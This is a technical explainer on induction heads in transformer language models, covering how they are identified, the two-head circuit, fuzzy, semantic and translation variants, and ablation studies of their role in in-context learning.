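# Fuzzy, Semantic and Concept-Level Induction Heads in Large Language Models

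## What an induction head does and how one is found

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that copies from earlier in the text. When the current word has appeared before, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and now reaches "Aunt" again, induction heads raise the probability of "Sally". The name comes from inductive reasoning, in which one infers that B will probably follow A again because it did before.

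*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) first described these heads, in models with only two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models also contain looser variants. Some match words that share a meaning, such as translations, and some help copy a long word as a unit. Researchers define and measure all of these against the plain induction head.

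### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are often whole words but can be pieces of words. The splits can look arbitrary. Tokenizers commonly keep " Ralph", with a space in front, as one token but split "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". The tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, *HeadVis*, 2026).

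For each token in the text, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

The layers come in two types. MLP layers process the vector at each position separately, while attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. An attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 1,024 heads across all its layers. Each head reads and writes only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so one head can leave information at a position without overwriting what another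 head put there.

Where a head attends and what it writes are separate matters, and different weights control them. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") controls where. Call the vector at the current position xᵢ and the vector at some earlier position xⱼ. One learned matrix turns xᵢ into a query, another turns xⱼ into a key, and their dot product gives an attention score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

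Here W_QK is the two matrices multiplied together. A function called softmax then converts the scores for all positions into weights A(i, j) that add up to one. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") controls what the head writes at position i, given those weights:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

An OV circuit copies if attending to a token raises that token's logit. Many heads that are not induction heads also have copying OV circuits, but induction heads differ from them in where they attend.

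### The two-head circuit

One head on its own can't do induction. Its attention score depends on the vectors at two positions, and at the bottom of the model the vector at "Sally" only identifies the token as "Sally". It holds no trace of the "Aunt" before it. Some earlier head has to put that information there, which is why the circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Sally" it reads "Aunt", and it adds to Sally's residual stream a vector that amounts to "the token before me was Aunt".
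2. In a later layer, the model has reached the second "Aunt". The induction head builds its query from that token. Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Sally" encodes "Aunt". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit now reads Sally's own identity and raises the logit of "Sally".

If there is no earlier match, the head mostly attends to the first token of the text and contributes nothing. The circuit compares tokens instead of looking them up in a stored table, so it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

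Elhage and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights. If a head compares tokens for sameness and then copies, both of its matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that they map a group of tokens back onto itself. This was true of all the induction heads in their two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues later tested the need for two layers by blending each key with the key from the previous position, so that the model no longer needed a previous-token head. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, but a one-layer model with blended keys showed the same abrupt improvement in using context that deeper models show when their induction heads form.

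In a replication, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how fully this account explains the heads in a two-layer model. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. These rules therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in such a small model.

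The mechanism is more complicated still in large models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), traced the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". They broke the residual stream down into "features", which are directions with a recognisable meaning. The first step worked much as the theory predicts. A small set of heads carried information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for "last token was Aunt" became active. The later heads compared tokens, but they also attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

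The basic arrangement, in which one attention layer prepares information that another reads, seems to carry over to larger models. Song, Xu and Zhong, in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), studied a range of pretrained models and proposed that early and late layers pass information through a shared subspace of the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a position-based version of the circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous "Aunt" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

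### The test on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because the wiring varies and is hard to read from the weights of a large model. Their test generates a string of random tokens, repeats it, and records what each head does during the repeat. An induction head must show two properties during the repeat.

**Prefix matching** concerns the QK circuit. At each token in the repeat, the head should attend to the token that followed its previous occurrence. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that goes to this position. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 random tokens, repeated once, and takes the score at position i from the attention to position i − 50 + 1. Position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so the score counts the attention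 from 60 to 11. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens and four copies. Some later work, including *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), calls the same quantity next-token matching.

**Copying** concerns the OV circuit. The head's output should raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues converted each head's output directly into logits, skipping the later layers, and measured how much of the increase went to the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample. They scaled the result from −1 to 1. A head whose output only becomes useful after later layers have processed it will therefore score low.

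Induction heads are tested on repeated random tokens because other behavior can look just like induction in ordinary text. For example, a head might attend from "Aunt" to "Sally" merely because names tend to follow "Aunt" in the training data. Random strings have no such regularities, so the only way to predict the next token is to find the earlier copy. Elhage and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest possible test for these heads.

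Both scores matter because a head can score high on one and low on the other. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that produce them. Its method was worse at identifying those examples when it relied on prefix matching alone than when it used the whole head.

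Heads that pass both tests can be rare. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted seven among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores form a continuum, so the count depends on the cut-off, and another study could reasonably choose a different one. The recipe with 50 tokens sets the cut-off at a bend in the ranked scores, but always keeps heads above 0.3 and excludes those below 0.1.

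The test also measures only exact matching, which is an important limitation here. Luger and colleagues note that a closely related score, computed on ordinary text, doesn't track heads that match on something looser than the exact token.

### Ablation and activation patching

A head's score on random tokens shows what it can do. To find out whether the model relies on the head for a task, researchers interfere with the head and see what changes.

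Ablation means removing a head's output, commonly in one of two ways. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the model. In the running example, one would ablate the induction heads and check whether the probability of "Sally" following the second "Aunt" drops.

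A drop shows that the head was doing something useful, but the size of the drop can be misleading because models sometimes contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so judging by the drop alone would have put the first head's importance at less than a third of its true value.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves one component's output, then inserts it while running the model on the Colosseum prompt. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark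 the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and call for a location, so patching leaves that shared information intact, whereas ablation might disturb it.

Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the right answer, while patching the other way tests whether the model needs that component. If either of two heads is enough on its own, patching them one at a time from intact to corrupted will reveal both, but patching from corrupted to intact will reveal neither of them.

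### In-context learning

In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A capable model given the lines "dog: chien" and "sea: mer", then "cheese:", will continue with "fromage", even without an instruction to translate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, popularized this style of prompting. Its tests typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples and measured accuracy on the next case.

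Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, comparing a model's loss (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Models predict later tokens better because they have more text to go on. After the early stage of training in which induction heads form, the loss was roughly 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token in models of very different sizes, so the probability of the correct token was about one and a half times as high there, on a geometric average. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed nearly all of this gain, but the team had no such ablations for its large models.

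"In-context learning" can mean either few-shot accuracy or falling loss, and a head could matter a great deal for one but little for the other. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) mainly uses few-shot accuracy, but also measures the difference in loss for comparison with earlier work.

### Where exact matching fails

Another translation prompt, this time from French to English, contains the line "mer: sea" and has now reached "pommes de terre:". The right continuation is "potatoes". The current token is a colon, and "sea" followed the previous colon, so a head that matches exact tokens will promote "sea".

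Suppose another part of the model produces "pot", the start of the word. The exact-matching head still can't predict the rest, because "pot" hasn't appeared before. Matching French tokens to English tokens one by one wouldn't work either. Feucht and colleagues, who use this example, split the French phrase into four tokens and the English word into two, "pot" and "atoes". The first French token, "p", has no meaning, and "terre" by itself means "earth".

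Yet models routinely translate such words. Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that induction heads in large models can match text that is merely similar. Feucht and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a separate set of heads copies the meaning of the whole word at once.

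## 2021–2022: Induction heads that also translate and match patterns

A plain induction head completes [A][B] … [A] with [B]. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some heads in large models follow a looser version of this rule:

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

Here A* only has to be similar to A, and B* only has to be similar to B. Suppose a text contains "le chien aboie" and later reaches "the dog". A* is "chien", B* is "aboie", A is "dog", and the head should help the model predict B, "barks". A head that did this at every step could translate a sentence word by word. The idea grew out of a remark the Anthropic group made in 2021, when it first described induction heads and compared them to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which handles a new case by finding the most similar old case and reusing what happened there.

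The looser rule requires both fuzzy matching and translation. The QK circuit has to treat "chien" as a match for "dog". Literal copying would then promote the French "aboie", so either the head's OV circuit or a later layer has to turn "aboie" into "barks".

The team also suggested that heads of this kind might carry out most of the in-context learning in large models. They graded their evidence for this as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, and as medium and correlational for large models. They gave their examples of translation and pattern matching, taken alone, the grade "plausibility".

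### Three heads from one model

Olsson and colleagues took their examples from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They chose three of its heads, scored them for copying and prefix matching on random tokens, and then examined what each did on more meaningful text. The copying score ranges from −1 to 1, and the prefix-matching score is a share of attention.

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
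|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The paper's table puts the pattern-matching head in layer 8, but its text puts it in layer 26, so the head's layer is uncertain. Both the web version and the PDF contain this mismatch. It doesn't affect the scores, but it matters for any claim about where in a model the more abstract heads sit.

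The literal copying head served as a baseline. Its test text was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, with the first few sentences repeated at the end. The head helped predict recurring names such as "Dursley", the phrase "a small son", and then the repeated sentences in full, each time by attending to the earlier occurrence. Although this head is the most literal of the three, it has the lowest prefix-matching score, meaning that the two abstract heads were better at finding exact matches in random text.

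For the translation head, the text was one sentence in English, French and German: "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen." As the model reads a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in step with the later one, so it plots as a rough diagonal, with deviations where word order and token counts differ. The German version ends in "gesehen habe", literally "seen have", so after "gesehen" the matching place in the English sentence lies further back, at "'ve". Exact matching could explain the head's attention at "temple", which is spelled the same in English and French, but not the whole pattern. Olsson and colleagues point out that older translation networks similarly attended to the word they were about to translate.

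The pattern-matching head faced an artificial task. Each line of the text contains two words and a number, and the kinds of words determine the number:

- a month and an animal: 0
- a month and a fruit: 1
- a colour and an animal: 2
- a colour and a fruit: 3

A typical line is "April frog: 0", and the model has to predict the number after each colon. Plain induction helps little because every number follows a colon. The head has to find earlier lines of the same type as the current one. On "January bird", it attended mainly to the number after "April fish" rather than the one after "grey bird", even though only "grey bird" shares a word with the current line. Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to correct positions.

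With four equally common types of line, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier numbers would put about 25% of it on the right type. A head that matched only one of the two words' categories would put about 50% there. So 65% suggests that the head used both words, although imperfectly. Some of that 65% may still come from exact repetition. The word lists are short enough that whole lines recur ("March fish" appears twice in the printed sample), and the paper gives no separate figure for lines that were new.

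### The translation head's low copying score

An induction head is supposed to pass tests of prefix matching and copying, and the translation head convincingly passes only the first. Its prefix-matching score of 0.85 is higher than the literal copying head's, but its copying score of 0.20, though positive, is far below the other two heads' scores. Olsson and colleagues describe all three heads as scoring highly on both tests, but they set no cut-off, so whether 0.20 is enough is a matter of judgement.

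They noticed a related problem on the translation text. Even when the head attended to the right word in the other language, it didn't always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, although its overall contribution was helpful. They guessed that later layers have to process the head's output further. This would also explain the low copying score, which is calculated without the later layers. The guess fits the task too, because copying "aboie" directly into an English translation would make the prediction worse. If the head instead wrote something like "the idea of barking", later layers would need to find the English word.

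A flaw in the copying test may also have contributed. The prefix-matching test put a special start token before the random tokens, which gives heads somewhere to attend when they find no match, but the team mistakenly left this token out of the copying test. They acknowledged that some heads score abnormally low without it, but did not say whether the translation head was one of them.

A 2026 study also uses the name "translation heads", but for a different set of heads, which appear later under the name "sentence-equivalence heads".

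### Induction as a search for the nearest neighbour

A head needs no special machinery to accept near matches, because softmax already allows for them. Take an invented example in which the current token is "dog". The words "dog", "chien" and "table" have all appeared earlier, each followed by some other word. The head compares "dog" with the keys at those following words, where each key carries information about the word before it. Suppose the QK circuit gives these match scores:

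| Earlier word | Match score | Share of attention | Share if "dog" had not appeared before |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0.88 | – |
| chien | 8 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| table | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Only the differences between scores matter, so a token that scores 2 higher than another gets about 7.4 times as much attention. When an exact match is available, the head acts mostly like a token induction head. When it is missing, "chien" gets more than 99% of the attention, even though its score is still 8. In both cases the head attends to the best match in the text, so it doesn't have to switch between copying and translating modes.

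Doubling all three scores would raise the share for "dog" to 98%, so larger scores make the head favor an exact match more strongly. Without an exact match, the head would still attend mostly to "chien". A real head also needs a way to ignore poor matches, and the first token of the text often provides one. In the example without an earlier "dog", if the first token scored 5, "chien" would still get 95% of the attention. If "chien" were also missing, leaving only "table", the first token would get 95% instead, and the head would contribute almost nothing.

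The example assumes a score of 8 for "chien". The QK circuit compares vectors, and the vectors for "dog" and "chien" can be similar if earlier layers have added their shared meaning to the residual stream. The key at "aboie" must also carry the meaning of "chien", so an earlier head has to copy that meaning forward one position after a still earlier layer has computed it. Fuzzy matching therefore needs more computation in earlier layers than exact matching, which can start from the token's identity alone.

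Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace these steps in their large model. They hypothesised that, unlike simple induction heads, its abstract heads match on more than the single preceding token, and match and copy abstract features of language instead of exact tokens.

### A proof that the circuit matches softly

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) later made part of this account rigorous through a theoretical study of induction on artificial sequences in which the last k tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Earlier analyses had assumed that an induction head attends only to exact matches of all k tokens. Such a head counts what followed each earlier occurrence of the same k tokens and predicts each continuation in proportion to its count. This works poorly when k is large, because exact repeats of a long context are rare, and any continuation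 that hasn't yet followed that context gets a probability of zero.

D'Angelo and colleagues proved that the circuit can do something more flexible. In their construction, k heads in the first layer copy the k preceding tokens to each position, and one head in the second layer compares contexts. For each earlier position s, that head computes a match score:

score(s) = β₁ · [the token before s equals the current token] + β₂ · [the token two before s equals the previous token] + … 

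Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and there are k of them. The numbers β₁, β₂ and so on set how much each agreement is worth. Softmax turns the scores into attention, and the probability of a token m is the total attention on the earlier positions that hold m:

P(m) = Σ exp(score(s)) over positions where m occurred ÷ Σ exp(score(s)) over all positions

If k = 2 and both β values are 2, a place where both tokens agree gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55. A place where one agrees gets e², or about 7.4, and a place where neither agrees gets 1, so eight partial matches outweigh one full match. As the β values grow, this soft rule approaches counting only exact matches. When both are 10, it takes about 22,000 partial matches to equal one full match.

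Statisticians developed similar methods for language models long before transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, for example, blends predictions from long contexts with predictions from shorter ones, which are less specific but have more data behind them. The classical version fixes the blend in advance, while the transformer adjusts it to the text, relying mainly on full matches when they are plentiful and on partial matches when there are no full ones. It also accepts matches with gaps, such as when the older token matches but the more recent one does not.

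A start token adds a different kind of smoothing. It always receives some attention, and in the construction it contributes equally to every possible next token. This has the same effect as adding a small constant to all the counts, so no token has a probability of zero.

To test whether training produces this circuit, the team trained small two-layer transformers, including standard ones with MLP layers, on sequences with k = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. The trained models showed the predicted attention patterns, and the softness of the attention depended on the task. In one version, the continuations of different contexts were independent. Models with a start token attended to exact matches and the start token, while models without one spread their attention over partial matches. In another version, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations.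 The models then used partial matches even when they had a start token, and they gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token. A hand-built model with two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂, did as well on this task as the fully trained ones.

The proof shows that induction circuits can and do grade their matches, but this is only half of the nearest-neighbour account. A partial match in this setting is a context in which some of the tokens are identical, so "dog" and "chien" would count as a complete mismatch, just like "dog" and "table". Evidence that induction circuits grade matches by meaning has to come from real language models.

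### Why the same head would do both jobs

It isn't obvious why a head that copies random tokens should also translate. Olsson and colleagues gave two possible explanations.

In one interpretation, literal copying is a special case of the abstract behaviour, just as translating from English into English is copying. A head that matches the current token to its closest counterpart will copy exactly whenever that counterpart is the token itself, as it always is in repeated random text.

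The other explanation is that the head's behavior depends on its input. The same weights that copy literally when the head reads token identities from the residual stream produce a more abstract match when it reads what earlier layers have added, such as a representation shared by "dog" and "chien". The two explanations could both be true, and the 2022 paper included no experiment that could distinguish them.

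A method from Kamath and colleagues gives a more direct view of what a head matches on. It uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from each position. If each vector is approximately a sum of features, the score can be multiplied out into a sum with one term for each pair of features:

score ≈ Σ (strength of feature f now) × (strength of feature g there) × (how well W_QK pairs f with g)

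Small extra terms cover whatever the features miss. Sorting the terms by size then gives a readable list of reasons the head attended where it did.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue. The text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", and the model completes it with "Sue". Two pairs of features made large contributions. The first paired a feature for "Mary" at the current position with a feature for "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue", which is the token match that the classic account predicts. The second paired a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the current position with the same feature at "Sue". Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

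Exact and loose matching can therefore both add to the same attention score. This would explain how a head could pass the random-token test and still match on meaning elsewhere, because random tokens have no systematic effect on the loose terms and the exact term determines the result. It also fits the explanation based on inputs fairly well, since features like "name of an aunt or uncle" have to come from earlier processing. But this account is an interpretation of a single prompt, and the team called even this a dramatic oversimplification. It also describes a group of heads rather than a single head. In the related "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to edit the inputs of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to stop the copying. They attributed the number of edits needed to other heads taking over. When they held the attention of the unedited heads fixed, they needed fewer than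 half as many edits.

Luger and colleagues found a particularly clear case in the same model, a head that matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so there is no exact match. The team broke down the attention score and found that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line paired with a feature for "newline after an 'ee' sound". This is the usual induction match with a sound in place of a token. They found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, related family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same position in two lists.

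They also looked at what the rhyme head writes, and found that it read a line break and promoted a line break. All of its fuzziness was in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copied like that of any token induction head. Such copying is enough for rhyme, where the right continuation after both words is the same token, but not for translation, where "aboie" has to become "barks". The rhyme head therefore supports the fuzzy-matching half of the [A*][B*] rule but provides little evidence about the fuzzy-copying half. Adam Scherlis's replication, published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, gives a hint of fuzzy copying. Scherlis reported that the OV circuits of induction heads in two-layer models copy tokens with "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens", but gave no figures.

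The evidence on depth is mixed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, as one would expect if loose matching depends on earlier processing. The order is reversed in the 2022 model, where the translation head is at layer 7 and the literal copying head is at layer 21. But three hand-picked heads can't establish a trend, and the model may well contain literal heads in earlier layers too.

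### Choosing between several earlier occurrences

Another kind of flexibility is matching on more than the current token, which matters when that token has appeared more than once with different continuations. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a plain induction head has two equally good matches for "San". The colons in the pattern-matching task were ambiguous in the same way, and the head apparently used the rest of the line to choose between them.

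Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that can make this choice. They built sequences by arranging a small set of random tokens in several fixed orders, repeating each order many times and shuffling the repeats. With three tokens, the orders might be "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the second order but "b" in the third, so the model has to recognise which order it is in. The main tests used eight tokens in four orders, each repeated eight times. A harder version arranged the orders themselves into larger repeating groups.

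Three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from context alone. The team identified the models' induction heads with the standard random-token test, then measured how often each head attended to a successor from the right context. The heads fell into two kinds. Static heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to successors regardless of context. Adaptive heads, in later layers, came to favour successors from the right context as the sequence went on.

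The same difference appeared in ordinary English. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, and then continues "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended to both about equally. The result held on average over 16 sentences, each tested with the two options in both orders. Some of these sentences require more than matching a nearby word, such as one where the writer's love of southern cuisine is the clue for choosing New Orleans over New York.

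Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance on the artificial sequences and severely damaged the largest model's performance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the models needed induction heads for the task. But the experiment removed static and adaptive heads together, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive ones contributed.

Saanum and colleagues also traced where the information about context comes from. They trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current stretch of tokens had the same order as the stretch before it. For some heads, which they named context matching heads, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. One such head, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When they ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended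 mostly to successors of the current token, but almost completely lost the ability to choose the successors from the right context.

That result is surprising if a previous-token head only passes on the identity of one token. The team suggested that a chain of such heads can carry information further, each moving it one position. Another context matching head attended to several preceding tokens directly. Either arrangement would let an induction head compare longer stretches of text, much as in the k-token construction of D'Angelo and colleagues.

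Heads in the same model can also differ in how much context they need. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined GPT-2 Small, which has several induction heads that seem redundant. It broke the attention layers' outputs into features and found that some of these heads specialise in matches several tokens long, while others respond to shorter ones.

Both kinds of selectivity differ from matching by meaning. An adaptive head on random sequences still needs an earlier occurrence of the same token, and context only determines which occurrence it attends to, whereas a rhyme or translation head can find a match for a token that has not appeared before. The 2022 pattern-matching head seems to combine selection by context with matching by meaning, because it selects among identical colons by the category of the words before them.

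### What behaviour on random tokens can show

The 2022 evidence for abstract induction heads was limited compared with later work. Olsson and colleagues reported finding many induction heads that can translate, but they showed only one and called their examples anecdotal. They did not report how many induction heads behave abstractly or how many abstract heads fail the induction test.

The large models were not ablated, so their attention patterns show that a head attends to the right word during translation, but not whether the model would translate any worse without it. Ablating every head in a model with ten times the parameters takes about twenty times the compute, because there are more heads to remove and each run takes more compute. In 2024, researchers began using ablations to test the role of induction heads in larger models.

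*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, makes the more basic objection that people often mix up two meanings of "induction head". The term can mean a mechanism, the two-head circuit that Anthropic found in tiny models, or a behaviour, matching and copying on repeated random tokens. A head in a large model can show the behaviour without using that mechanism, and the behaviour may be a small part of what the head does.

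According to the essay, random text removes almost everything a head could normally use, including grammar, topic and meaning. A head that does something complicated on real text might use plain induction there because nothing else works. For example, no one could have guessed from its scores on random tokens that the essay's translation head follows a sentence across three languages.

Another example comes from GPT-2 Small, which should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads responsible and their roles. Name movers copy the right name into the prediction, while induction heads act earlier and influence the name movers indirectly. Two heads of each kind rank in the top tenth of the model's heads on both copying and prefix matching, so the random-token test puts all four in the same class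 despite their different roles in this circuit.

Later findings support the objection. The static and adaptive heads that Saanum and colleagues described all passed the same random-token test, and only a harder task separated them. Luger and colleagues found a similar problem with a head that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line length. On a wide range of text, this head also linked the two halves of years such as 1776 and joined the pieces of long words. They found that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of text.

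This is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' observation that the same head copied random tokens and tracked a translation. The disagreement is over which of these is the head's main function. Their hypothesis was attractive because, if induction is the basic operation and translation extends it, an understanding of small models carries over to large ones. The essay suggests instead that such a head may be a general processor of context that performs only induction on random text. This is very close to one of Olsson and colleagues' own explanations, in which a more general algorithm reverts to copying when given a repeated sequence.

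The test can also miss heads. A comment under *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes an experiment on GPT-2 Small that replaced the distant part of the text in one head's input with text from an unrelated document, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but scored low on the induction test, and it was unclear what they were doing. If any of them match by meaning but cannot match exact tokens, a search that starts with repeated random tokens will miss them.

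## 2024: Ablations on few-shot tasks, and heads that complete relations

Olsson and colleagues had observed abstract induction heads attending to sensible positions, but they had not tested whether a large model needed those heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested this on two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, introduced the name "semantic induction heads" for heads that link related words. Later papers often cite the two studies together as evidence about induction and meaning, although the studies examined different heads and used almost opposite methods.

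### Removing the top 1% and 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova chose their heads by exact matching alone. They repeated 50 random tokens four times, leaving out the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary, and averaged each head's prefix-matching score over five such sequences. They skipped the copying test because earlier work had found high copying scores in many heads that matter little. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that a high score is only a proxy, so these are induction heads in the behavioural sense, which *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes from the mechanistic sense.

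They then removed the top 1% and the top 3% of heads, roughly 10 and 31 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, and 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. They used mean ablation, averaging over 500 long passages of ordinary English. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, since some layers matter more than others regardless of what their heads do. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which borrowed the method, also excluded the 300 highest-scoring heads from its random control so that the control would not remove strong induction heads.

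In the main tasks, the model labelled short sequences after seeing a few labelled examples. Three tasks used letters. In one, the model had to distinguish sequences such as "P L P L" (labelled "Foo") from random letters ("Bar"). The other two used patterns like "F L L L" and "V G M G V". The remaining tasks used pairs of words, like the month-and-animal task of 2022. A fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". A harder version crossed the categories to make four labels. A second set of tasks used vegetables, vehicles, body parts and instruments.

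In the two-label word tasks, Crosbie and Shutova kept the query's words out of the examples, so the model had to recognise the categories. If the query was "mango shark", no example could be "mango monkey".

These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

| Task (number of examples) | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
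|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (10) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Fruit–animal or furniture–profession (5) | 83.1 | 72.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
| The same (10) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| The same categories, four labels (20) | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Removing ten of these heads takes away most of the model's ability on the repeated-letter task, while removing random heads does much less damage. InternLM2-20B held up better on most tasks, but with four labels its score fell from 77.3% to 41.3% when the top 3% of heads were removed, compared with 73.1% when random heads were removed.

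With ten examples, though, removing the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 points on the repeated letters but only 3.2 on the fruit and furniture task, the opposite of what one would expect if these heads specialised in meaning. Exact matching can help directly with the letters. At the second "P" of "P L P L", an ordinary token induction head will predict "L", and the model could use that correct prediction to recognise the pattern. Part of the gap may also be a ceiling effect, since a model that gets 99.4% right can lose a good deal of confidence before it starts to make mistakes. With only five examples, accuracy on the fruit and furniture task fell by 11 points.

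The size of the loss also depends on the method used to remove heads. Replacing the top 3% with zeros left the ten-example word task at 79.2%, compared with 69.4% when using averages. The conditions ranked in the same order under both methods.

### Ordinary language tasks and arbitrary labels

Crosbie and Shutova repeated the ablations on seven standard classification tasks, including sentiment in film reviews, hate speech and whether a sentence expresses an opinion. A model can often do these tasks without examples, so they measured the "ICL benefit", the accuracy with ten examples minus the accuracy with none. In the opinion task, examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%. With the top 1% of induction heads removed, examples raised accuracy only from 52.7% to 60.7%, a 63.8% smaller benefit. Removing random heads reduced the benefit by 11.8%.

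Some of these percentages can be misleading. On the sentiment task, the benefit of examples fell by 113%, meaning that examples now made the model slightly worse. But examples had originally raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 92.4% to 94.6%, so a small change in accuracy produced a large percentage.

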